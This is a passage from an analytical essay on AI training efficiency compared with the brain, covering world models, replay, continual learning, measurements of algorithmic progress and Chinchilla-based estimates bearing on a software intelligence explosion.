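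Imagined practice helps, but the agent is still far less data-efficient than a human. The recordings amount to 106 days of continuous play, and the agent succeeded less than once in a hundred attempts. The world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so the researchers also helped with long-term planning by supplying the sequence of intermediate goals. A person can plan to find iron and then dig deeper without imagining every key press. In a LessWrong discussion of the data gap, one reader called this ability to plan in large steps crucial to human learning and said that few world models have it.

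More promisingly, Dreamer 4 needed a record of the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of Minecraft video. With that partial record, it predicted the effects of actions 85% to 100% as well as with the full record, depending on the measure. If this holds outside Minecraft, a world model could learn mostly from ordinary web video, which developers already have in abundance but which has no record of anyone's key presses.

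Generating imagined play in one simple video game takes Dreamer 4 about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or a fifteenth of the brain's assumed speed. The model predicts 20 frames a second, and each frame has 256 tokens and requires four passes through a network of 1.6 billion parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

Prediction errors also build up over an imagined trajectory. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a newer system for robots that keeps retraining its world model on the latest policy's attempts, because a fixed world model fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. Another newer system predicts several future frames in parallel so that long trajectories take less computation.

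### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark allows a program 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The human players used for comparison had a similar amount of practice. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a program that runs 16 short simulations in its world model before each move, concentrating on the actions that look best. It beat the human score in 15 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1, its median score across the games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43.

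That is a big improvement in data efficiency. DQN, a well-known program from the 2010s, needed 500 times as much play to reach scores similar to those of the first EfficientZero, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). But the averages hide some very poor results:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
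| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 99.8 |

The program does best in games that reward quick reactions with frequent points. In *Private Eye*, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, points are too rare for the program to learn much from them. In nine of the 26 games, humans scored higher than every program in the comparison.

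It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the world model. BBF, a program with no world model but a larger network and more training on old experience, had a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92. MuZero, the design EfficientZero builds on, has a world model, but its median was only 0.23. A world model seems neither necessary nor sufficient for most of the gain.

Planners with similar scores can also use very different amounts of compute. On 20 simulated robot tasks, EfficientZero V2 averaged 723 points and another planner, TD-MPC2, averaged 741. On the one task where Wang and colleagues measured compute, EfficientZero V2 used 4.7 × 10^7 FLOP per decision and TD-MPC2 used 3.6 × 10^10, about 770 times as many. The main reason is that TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 future states for each decision, while EfficientZero V2 predicts 32.

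Work in 2026 has focused on training one model to play many games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that a single model averaged 110% of the human score across the benchmark. EfficientZero V2 scored much higher, at 243%, but it trains a separate network for each game.

Jooyeon Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, found that larger world models did worse in some games when trained on one game at a time, but better in every game when trained on all 26 together. Policies trained entirely inside a world model reached a median of 77% of expert level. However, the 100,000 recorded steps for each game came from an expert program that had trained for hundreds of millions of steps.

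The programs compare surprisingly well with the brain on computation. The single model trained for about 3.5 hours per game on a computer with RTX 4090 graphics cards. One such card performs at most about 10^18 FLOP in that time, while a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 7 × 10^18 in two hours of play. Unless the computer had more than seven cards, the model used no more computation than the brain does in those two hours, and it learned without a person's years of earlier learning. But the game worlds are tiny, and the programs still fail in the ones that need the most exploring.

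### World models for language agents

A language model can act as a world model for another language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one with 397 billion parameters that predicts what a computer will display after a command, or what a search engine will return. Its developers used it to train a smaller agent, with 35 billion parameters, on searches about invented worlds. On a test of real web searches, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A copy trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same number of training steps.

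Simulated practice worked well only with careful instructions for the simulator. In a test of multi-step tasks across 32 software applications, ordinary simulated practice lowered the agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5. When the developers specified what was in each database and which errors the simulator should introduce, the score rose to 36.1.

The developers also trained an agent to predict the computer's responses. This raised its score on a test of command-line work from 33.3 to 39.6, even though it hadn't practised any such tasks. This is good evidence that learning to predict consequences makes an agent better at acting. But the world model learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions, so the result isn't evidence of human-like data efficiency. The developers say the purpose is to improve agents, not to reduce costs.

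An agent can also consult a world model each time it acts. WebDreamer, a system for using websites, considers three possible actions, simulates each one three times and scores every simulation ten times, so it produces 90 scores to choose one action. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tests this kind of planning and finds that it helps little when the agent has a tutorial. That makes sense, since a tutorial already describes what most of the actions will do.

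Self-driving cars are another reason to doubt that world models explain most of the gap. Waymo and Tesla train their software inside simulators learned from video, but the software still needs far more driving than a teenager does.

### Replay during rest and sleep

When an animal rests after exploring a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a structure important for memory, repeat their firing patterns from the maze. These replays often come with brief bursts of fast electrical activity called ripples. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* reviews experiments in which disrupting ripples impaired memory and lengthening them improved it, so replay probably helps store what the animal has learned.

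Replay also happens outside the hippocampus. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into five holes in the right order, which took about 1,900 trials on average. During sleep, cells in the striatum, a region involved in habits and skills, replayed the sequence at speeds from a fifth of normal to 20 times normal. The content of the replay predicted how much the mice later improved, and replay continued even after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus. When, just after early training sessions, the researchers blocked a receptor involved in changing synapses, the mice lost about a day's progress.

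Brains seem to replay experiences selectively. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* links replay to rewards that were better or worse than expected. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* instead predicts more replay of experiences that an animal has had repeatedly.

EfficientZero V2 uses a software version of replay. For each new step of play, it trains on 256 stored steps, favouring those it predicted badly. It also searches again from each older situation with its current world model, because an earlier, weaker version of the program chose the moves that followed. Without this second search, its score fell from 61,810 to 26,023 in *Asterix* and from 16,058 to 9,463 in *Q\*bert*.

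By this count, two hours of play become about 500 hours of review, and Byrnes objects to leaving that review out of comparisons with people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from 40 million games of self-play. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. People have to stop paying attention to the world to replay a memory or imagine a game of chess, so for them this kind of practice replaces sensory experience instead of adding to it.

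Byrnes's objection is right about data efficiency. If imagined practice counts, EfficientZero V2 had about 250 times as much practice as the human players. The objection matters less for compute, because the usual totals for AI training include replay and the 10^24 FLOP figure for the brain includes sleep.

The mouse results suggest a limit on how much unconscious practice people do. A reader proposed to Byrnes that people do a huge amount, but Byrnes didn't find this plausible. If a person replayed experiences at 20 times normal speed for all eight hours of every night, each night would add ten waking days of experience. That would multiply experience by 11, or about 1 OOM, while the gap in language data is at least 4.6 OOMs. The true multiple is surely much smaller, because replay comes in bursts of 100 to 400 milliseconds and is often less than 20 times normal speed.

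### Choosing what to practise

People can look for the information they lack, which could let them learn from less data. Suppose a learner wants to know which of 1,000 temperatures is the lowest at which a material melts. A learner who can choose which temperatures to test needs only ten tests, because each one can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Testing temperatures at random would usually take hundreds of tests or more. Few real subjects divide so neatly, so the example shows only that choosing well can save a lot of data.

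Tsividis and colleagues' program EMPA did far worse when it explored at random, which is some experimental evidence that deliberate exploration helps. The novelty rewards in Agent57 are a cruder way to encourage it.

A fixed curriculum, in which a teacher arranges the material from easy to hard, has helped much less. In the BabyLM Challenge, such curricula improved results little. The essay that Byrnes was answering also points out that children learn most things without a curriculum, and that adults become fluent in a language faster through immersion than in a classroom. One likely reason is that a fixed order doesn't adapt to what each learner already knows.

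Feedback on a learner's own mistakes does adapt in this way. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a language model to program. In one, the model imitates answers written by a better-informed copy of itself. In the other, it writes its own answers and the better-informed copy corrects them. The model learned more with the second method and lost less of its other skills.

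Qwen-AgentWorld's developers can also use its simulator to train an agent on a specific weakness. They told the simulator to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent had to open the pages. The agent went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the copy trained on live search fell to 1.5. But the developers chose which weakness to work on, which a good student can often do alone.

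### Learning without forgetting

A person who learns a new programming language doesn't usually forget how to do arithmetic, but neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages older abilities. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which further training harmed language models' reasoning, reading comprehension and ability to follow instructions. Existing remedies require extra data, computation or model components.

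*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model using its own ability to learn from its prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees an expert's demonstration. Another copy, the student, attempts the task without the demonstration, and training moves its answers towards what the teacher would have written. Because the student trains on its own answers, its behaviour changes less than it would if it copied the expert's words. One model learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

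Six months later, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested this family of methods and called the training signal "powerful yet fragile". *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes changing the whole training schedule. For as long as it is in use, a model would alternate between a waking phase, in which it picks up temporary information, and a sleeping phase, in which it moves that information into its weights.

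Continual learning could be very useful in practice, because it would let models keep what they learn during a session instead of losing it when the session ends. It would do less to reduce the cost of pretraining, which uses most of the data.

### The brain's learning rule

Engineers train neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how each weight contributed to it. Suppose neuron A sends a signal to neuron B, and B's output is wrong. The right change to the synapses leading into A depends on how strongly A affects B, which a computer can look up. In a brain, the synapse from A to B carries signals only in that direction, so the error would need a separate path back with a matching strength.

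Backpropagation also requires separate forward and backward phases and coordinated updates across many layers, and neuroscientists know of no obvious way for the brain to do either. The brain is therefore unlikely to use the textbook version, but it could use something close to it. Adam Marblestone told Patel that the brain might use "crappy versions of backprop" that reach back through only a few layers, but that nobody knows.

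Marblestone also suggested that the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model mainly learns to predict the next token. Xu and colleagues took a small step in this direction by training models on text with hidden words.

Researchers have designed several learning rules that rely on information available near each synapse. In predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, the network runs repeatedly until its activity settles, then changes its weights. Target propagation trains extra networks to carry information backwards. The repeated runs and the extra networks both take computation. If a network with N parameters needed 20 forward passes to settle, each training token would take at least 40N FLOP, compared with 6N for backpropagation.

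Local rules can still do well when memory is scarce. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) compares one with backpropagation on handwritten digits that arrive as a series of separate tasks. Both methods could store some old examples and replay them. With room for 200 examples, the local rule got 83.0% right and the best version of backpropagation got 77.1%. With room for 5,000, backpropagation was ahead, 95.7% to 93.8%. This is a very small problem by current standards, and data centres usually have plenty of storage.

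The brain's rule has to work with slow, noisy cells that communicate mostly with their neighbours. GPUs don't have those limits, so there is little reason to expect a rule suited to those limits to beat backpropagation on a GPU. Researchers have also spent a long time looking for better optimizers, the methods that turn backpropagation's results into changes in the weights. According to the essay Byrnes was answering, labs still use Adam, an optimizer more than ten years old, although newer ones such as Muon bring real improvements. The known alternatives give no sign of a much better learning rule, but this doesn't rule one out, because nobody can test the brain's rule without knowing what it is.

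### What has reached frontier models

Frontier models are already routinely trained on their own attempts, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A reader in the same LessWrong discussion pointed out that this method became central to every frontier model within one year, 2025, so a method that works in small experiments can spread quickly.

Among world models, Qwen-AgentWorld comes closest to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in scale, at about a quarter of its total size. It improved an agent of its own size by only about 4 points on the web-search test, from 70.1 to 74.0, compared with 16 points for the smaller agent. EfficientZero V2-style planning and replay have had their best results in games and simulated robots. The comparison of local learning rules used handwritten digits. Self-distillation for continual learning is less than a year old, and the evidence on its reliability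 is mixed.

The essay estimates a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving around the clock is 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the 30 hours Byrnes assumes for a teenager but less than a fifth of the hours the teenager has been awake. The essay also estimates that the system would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer.

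## Why AI software may stop short of brain efficiency

AI software could fall short of the brain's learning efficiency for two reasons. Matching the brain may be impossible on the chips that developers use, or developers may run out of money, ideas or computing power before they find a program that does it. Davidson and colleagues estimated only the limit on what software could achieve in principle, and warned that progress could slow long before reaching it because of diminishing returns, regulation or other factors.

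In Forethought's model, software progress can start to slow well before software matches the brain's efficiency. Suppose that r, the returns to software research, starts at Forethought's median of 1.2, and that software starts 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below the ceiling. The model lowers r by 0.12 for each OOM of progress, so r falls below 1 after 1.7 OOMs. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last, although software is still more than 2 OOMs short of the brain and more than 8 short of the ceiling.

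### Chips built for dense arithmetic

The brain's efficiency may depend on its hardware, so AI software running on GPUs may not be able to match it. A synapse stores its strength and uses it in the same place, while a GPU has to fetch numbers from separate memory before it can multiply them. Jacob Cannell estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a high-end GPU can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP/s but only about 10^12 memory operations a second, so it must use each number it fetches about a thousand times to run at full speed. The brain's spikes are too scattered to allow much reuse, so a GPU imitating them would run well below full speed.

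Limited memory speed could use up much of the headroom. In the central estimate, the brain handles 10^14 spikes a second for a billion seconds, or 10^23 spikes in total. At 10 FLOP each, that is 10^24 FLOP. If a GPU had to fetch one number from memory for every spike, it would need 10^11 seconds. In that time, a GPU doing ordinary training at 40% of its top speed would perform 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The brain's method would therefore take as long on GPUs as an ordinary training run with 40 times as many FLOP, which would reduce GPT-6 Astra's headroom from 3 OOMs to 1.4. Cannell estimates that training a human-level system on GPUs would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, depending largely on how much memory speed matters.

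Developers usually get around slow memory by processing many examples at once, so that they fetch the model's weights only once for all of them. A single learner that has one experience at a time, as a child does, can't do this. Engineers could run a thousand copies of a brain-like learner in parallel, but this would help only if they could merge what the copies learned. Nobody knows whether the brain's way of learning would allow that. For example, if one copy spent an hour driving a truck while another spent it baking, it might not be possible to combine them into a single model with both skills.

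Evolution also shaped the brain's hardware and learning method together, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to rely on existing chips. Forethought acknowledges this disadvantage and the problem of memory access, but still expects AI to gain more from escaping biology's constraints than it loses.

The best reply is that AI developers don't have to copy the brain spike by spike. How far software can improve depends on the best method for GPUs, and engineers are good at adapting ideas to their chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro already uses only 3% of its parameters on each token, but it uses them in large blocks that suit the hardware. A similar adaptation might work for a brain-like method. However, the brain is evidence that 10^24 FLOP of sparse computation is enough, and a method redesigned for dense arithmetic might need more.

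### Paying for data efficiency with compute

The 2026 LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering argues that the large gap in data is a poor guide to how much compute better software could save. Most known ways to learn from less data, such as ensembles, world models and replay, do more computation on each real example. Training on cellular automata saves both data and compute, but the essay predicts that such easy improvements will run out, and that developers will then have to use more compute to learn from less data.

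The essay explains the brain's efficiency in the same way. An animal's lifespan limits how much it can experience, so it makes sense for evolution to produce a huge network that learns as much as possible from each experience. That approach would be a very inefficient use of a fixed amount of compute if data were plentiful. AI labs have had plenty of text but too few chips, so they have trained smaller networks on much more data.

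Closing the data gap could therefore increase the compute needed for training. A method that needed a thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data but 10,000 times as much computation per token would use ten times as much training compute in total.

Byrnes replied that his low estimate of the compute AI will need comes mostly from guessing how much computation the brain does, not from data efficiency. He conceded that one could coherently think of the brain as an enormous language model that needs little data because of its size, but he doesn't believe it. Brains keep learning throughout life, for example, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a Transformer, the network design behind current language models.

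Byrnes is right that the essay doesn't weaken the direct comparison of compute, because the brain's 10^24 FLOP already includes replay, imagination and whatever else it does to learn from so little data. If that figure is correct, human data efficiency is possible with a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. The essay shows only that known methods don't achieve this, and its author admitted to Byrnes that this view might come from "lacking imagination about what alternative algorithms are possible". The essay is more convincing about what labs will do next, since they have to start from the methods they know.

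### How fast software has improved

Forethought cites the historical record as a reason to doubt its own estimate of how far AI software can improve. Training a model to GPT-2's level became about 100 times more efficient over three years, and Epoch AI's researchers found no example of a much bigger gain. The low end of Forethought's estimate is a gain of 6 orders of magnitude, which is 10,000 times larger than that.

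The standard measurement comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a scaling law in which better algorithms make each parameter and token contribute more to performance every year. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is almost a 3-fold improvement each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

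Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since become more doubtful about such figures. In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, he notes that his study assumed all labs had equally good software at any given time. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is now about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is still higher than his old estimate, partly because it includes training done after pretraining.

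MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates even faster rates by tracking the fall in compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. The median in its data is a 16-fold reduction a year, and it forecasts a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Better data and a few changes that pay off at scale

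GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10-fold a year would imply a million-fold gain between them. Ho finds it hard to explain a gain that large by better algorithms alone, since the two models don't look that different. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of seven public training recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Improving both together raised it about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), well short of 44-fold, the product of the two separate gains.

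Carefully filtering training text may help large models less than small ones, because large models have room to learn from messier text. The supply of text to filter is also limited, because most of the newer datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages.

Distillation is another way to get better data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and copying it doesn't by itself produce a more capable one. Distillation therefore contributes much more to downward gains than to upward ones.

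Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from small models. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer. But the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the researchers could account for a gain of 3,360-fold:

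| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold |

A lab that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would have seemed to make rapid software progress for years. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models. These models seem to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs as labs scale them up, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold, so there is no progress by that comparison.

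The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, which Ho calls heroic, and better-tuned LSTMs could have narrowed the gap. Still, Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks the core learning algorithm has improved less than 10-fold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

One of Byrnes's examples is nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He guesses that this 600-fold saving could combine a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from data, 5-fold from the learning algorithm and 2.5-fold from using the chips better. On those guesses, software improved 100-fold, but that took seven years.

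The table below shows how long software would take to improve by 3 OOMs, the estimated gap between GPT-6 Astra and the brain, if each rate continued.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Time to gain 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 15 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 7 years |
| Anson Ho's 2026 best guess | 10-fold | 3 years |
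| MIRI | 20-fold | 2.3 years |

### Upward gains may be larger

All these rates describe how fast researchers have found improvements, not how many remain. The 100-fold gain for GPT-2 is also a downward gain, because it measures how much less compute developers need to reach an old level of performance. When a reader pointed this out, Davidson agreed that it weakened the historical argument against a high ceiling.

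Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that upward gains can be larger. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, but 29 times as much to reach a better one, so a lab that switched to Transformers would have gained more if it used them to reach the better loss. This is only one change, though, and nobody seems to have measured upward gains across the whole history of language models. One could do so by using today's methods to train the best possible model with GPT-2's compute, then estimating how much compute the methods of 2019 would have needed to match it.

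### Cannell's case that the brain is already efficient

Cannell thinks the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, meaning that nobody could improve it much in one respect without making it worse in another. Neural circuits evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and distantly related animals ended up with similar designs. AI researchers then rediscovered the same general design, which Cannell describes as approximate Bayesian inference using neural networks. He therefore thinks a radically better design is unlikely to exist.

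He also points to video games. Each new generation of hardware let programmers do more, but they soon learned to use nearly all of its capacity, and no engineer is likely to make a modern game engine run on a graphics card from 2000. If AI software is similar, programmers will make most of the possible improvements on a given chip within a few years.

In a discussion of the post, one critic said that Cannell's case about software was far weaker than his case about hardware. According to the critic, Cannell gave evidence that human vision uses close to the fewest possible steps and then discussed current AI, but made no argument that covered reasoning in general. Cannell agreed that the software argument was "softer and less quantitative", but said that his record of predictions supported it. He had predicted the success of large neural networks well before it happened.

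The history of the Transformer counts against his view. LSTMs and Transformers are both neural networks, so both count as the general solution that evolution found, yet Transformers may be hundreds of times more efficient than LSTMs at scale. Settling on neural networks therefore leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Cannell's numbers don't rule out a substantial gap either. If 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a human-level system, GPT-6 Astra used 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as necessary. Cannell was mainly arguing against the idea that an AI system could improve itself by many orders of magnitude within hours or days, and he expects some further gains in software.

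### Experiments that fixed hardware can't run

Even if a much better method exists, researchers may not recognise it without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change that helps at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, and that some such changes might make small models worse. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and then failed at large scale.

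Forethought allows for this when it estimates r. It lowers r from 4 to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, then to 1.7 because researchers no longer get the easy improvements that come with new scales of hardware. The second adjustment is based on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 9 months by Epoch AI's measure but every 16 months by a method that held capability fixed.

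Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate the effect on language models. As compute grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that improvement would have come from the Transformer.

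However, the same article argues that this could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely. If each new scale makes new kinds of improvement possible, a lab whose compute stops growing at 10^32 FLOP per training run might still have many improvements left to find that nobody could have noticed at 10^27 FLOP.

A shortage of chips doesn't stop progress altogether. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale.

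Better data may depend less on large experiments. Patel and Han note that automated researchers could test many changes to a dataset simply by training on different versions of it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

Byrnes replies instead that he expects the next major approach to AI to need very little compute, which would make experiments fast. A lab with 10^21 FLOP/s, Forethought's example, could perform a human lifetime's 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes, so it could test more than 80 complete versions of a brain-like learner every day. A single training run of 10^28 FLOP would take the same lab almost four months. In practice, each test would take longer because it would involve many small steps in sequence, and the first versions would probably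 be much less efficient than the brain. A lab might have to improve them a great deal before its experiments needed so little compute.

Ho thinks the need for larger training runs makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, but not impossible. If AI systems take over AI research, he thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of about five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

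## Why the limit may lie far beyond the brain

The brain has handicaps that a machine wouldn't have. People live for a few decades, spend much of that time on things unrelated to their profession, and think with cells that pass signals slowly. Forethought lists seven ways a learner could do better and estimates the potential efficiency gain from each. From these estimates it concludes that the effective limit lies 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain, on top of the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to catch up with it.

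| Source of gain | Range | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| The brain learns from too little data | 10 to 100,000-fold | The top end from the Chinchilla scaling law |
| Little of the data is relevant | 3 to 10-fold | The low end from hours of study per day |
| The data could be much better | 3 to 300-fold | Guesses |
| Brain algorithms must suit living tissue | 3 to 100-fold | Guesses |
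| Some people learn much better than others | 3 to 10-fold | The top end from a rough conversion of IQ into compute |
| Better learning algorithms may exist | 3 to 30-fold | Guesses |
| People coordinate slowly, through language | 3 to 10-fold | Guesses |
| All seven multiplied | 7,000 to 9 × 10^13-fold | |

Only three of the fourteen numbers in the seven ranges come from a calculation. The largest of them, 100,000, contributes more to the total than any other number in the table.

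### Too little experience for so many synapses

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a compute-optimal language model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Forethought counts each of the brain's 10^14 synapses as a parameter and each second of a thirty-year education as one data point, which gives 10^9 data points, or one for every 100,000 synapses. If the law applied to the brain, a far smaller network trained on somewhat more data could do equally well with much less compute.

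With the corrected constants, the calculation goes like this:

1. The loss from limited size is A/N^α = 482.01 / (10^14)^0.3478 = 0.007.
2. The loss from limited data is B/D^β = 2085.43 / (10^9)^0.3658 = 1.064.
3. Together they come to 1.071, and nearly all of it is due to the shortage of data.
4. The cheapest network with the same loss satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β. This splits the 1.071 into 0.549 for size and 0.522 for data.
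5. Solving for each gives N = (482.01 / 0.549)^(1/0.3478), or about 290 million parameters, and D = (2085.43 / 0.522)^(1/0.3658), or about 7 billion data points.
6. By the 6ND formula, the brain takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the small network 1.2 × 10^19. The ratio is 49,000, or 4.7 OOMs.

The original Chinchilla constants give a gain of 4.5 orders of magnitude. Tamay Besiroglu, who led the work that corrected those constants, got the same figure when he wrote code to do this calculation properly. Forethought had earlier read a gain of more than 5 orders of magnitude off a chart.

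Forethought starts its range at only 10-fold because it acknowledges that the brain could have a completely different balance between size and data. But it finds it very plausible that the brain is badly undertrained, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years.

### Fewer connections than a honeybee

The small network in step 5 has 290 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. So if the brain followed the Chinchilla law, an animal with less than a third of a honeybee's synapses could match a human expert after 7 billion seconds (about 220 years) of experience, which is very hard to believe.

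Comparing the brain with real language models leads to the same conclusion. The formula predicts a loss of 2.89 for the brain and 2.01 for GPT-3 (lower is better), which implies that a human expert is far less capable than GPT-3. But GPT-3 couldn't do an expert's research however long it ran, and language models with a few hundred million parameters, such as the smaller versions of GPT-2, are weaker still.

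People are bad at predicting the next token, as Gwern points out, so a person's loss might not be far from 2.89. But then the small network would match people only at predicting text, and the calculation would have no bearing on the ability to do research, which is what the forecast is about.

So the brain can't lie on the Chinchilla curve in any sense that helps the argument. It could still be undertrained by the standards of its own curve. Suppose the brain follows a law of the same form with different constants, and let *s* be the share of its avoidable loss that comes from limited size, with the rest coming from limited data. The compute saved by the best balance between the two is then:

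saving = [β / ((α + β)s)]^(1/α) × [α / ((α + β)(1 − s))]^(1/β)

In the calculation above, *s* is 0.6%, which gives the 49,000-fold saving. With the same exponents, the saving would be 20-fold if *s* were 10% and 1.7-fold if it were 30%. Nobody has measured *s* for people, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since that would mean varying brain size and the amount of experience separately. The brain's exponents are also unknown.

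The result also depends heavily on what counts as a data point. One per second is a convention, and other choices are just as defensible. A brain takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to act on what it sees, which suggests five to ten data points a second. Patel's estimate for all the senses works out to about 260 tokens per waking second. The table below repeats the calculation for different rates. It compares each network with the standard 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime, because the way we count a brain's experience doesn't change how much computation the brain does.

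| Data points per second | Cheapest network with the same loss | Training FLOP | Saving compared with 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^19 | 80,000-fold |
| 10 | 3.2 billion parameters, 69 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10^21 | 760-fold |
| 100 | 34 billion parameters, 650 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | 7.5-fold |
| 1,000 | 340 billion parameters, 5.8 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | None |

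Each tenfold increase in the rate cuts the saving about a hundredfold. At 1,000 data points a second, the brain would already be about 12 times more efficient than the best network on the Chinchilla curve. It is still reasonable to think that people would benefit from more experience than a lifetime allows, but the calculation can't show that the benefit is worth 4 or 5 OOMs.

### Lessons a learner could skip

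An expert in machine learning has spent only a fraction of their life learning things that help with AI research. Forethought assumes they averaged at most eight hours a day of focused learning, and probably much less if subjects like poetry and history are excluded. The low end of Forethought's range, according to a footnote in its paper, comes from the fact that an AI system could study for 24 hours a day, three times as long.

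The high end of 10-fold would mean 2.4 hours a day, and a rough count suggests a similar figure. Thirteen years of school at 6 hours a day and 180 days a year come to about 14,000 hours. Another 20,000 hours for university and the first years of work bring the total to 34,000. That is about an eighth of the 263,000 hours in thirty years, or about 3 hours a day.

However, comparing 8 hours with 24 counts sleep as wasted time, although the brain uses some of it to consolidate memories. If a machine had to do equivalent work, the fair comparison would be with the 16 waking hours, and the low end would be 2-fold instead of 3-fold.

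Time outside lessons isn't necessarily wasted either. Davidson and colleagues used a similar list of improvements in February 2025, and a reader on LessWrong found the resulting 13 orders of magnitude implausible. The reader thought people spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a model of the world, and that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years of this process. If so, better schooling would do little to reduce the total amount of learning a person needs.

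One of the note's three writers asked whether this meant that learning from age five or six could become orders of magnitude more efficient while learning in the early years could not. The reader more or less agreed, saying that learning in the first year or two seemed close to an evolutionary equilibrium, while learning at around age ten was presumably far from one. For the first claim, the reader cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on how much young children resemble chimpanzees.

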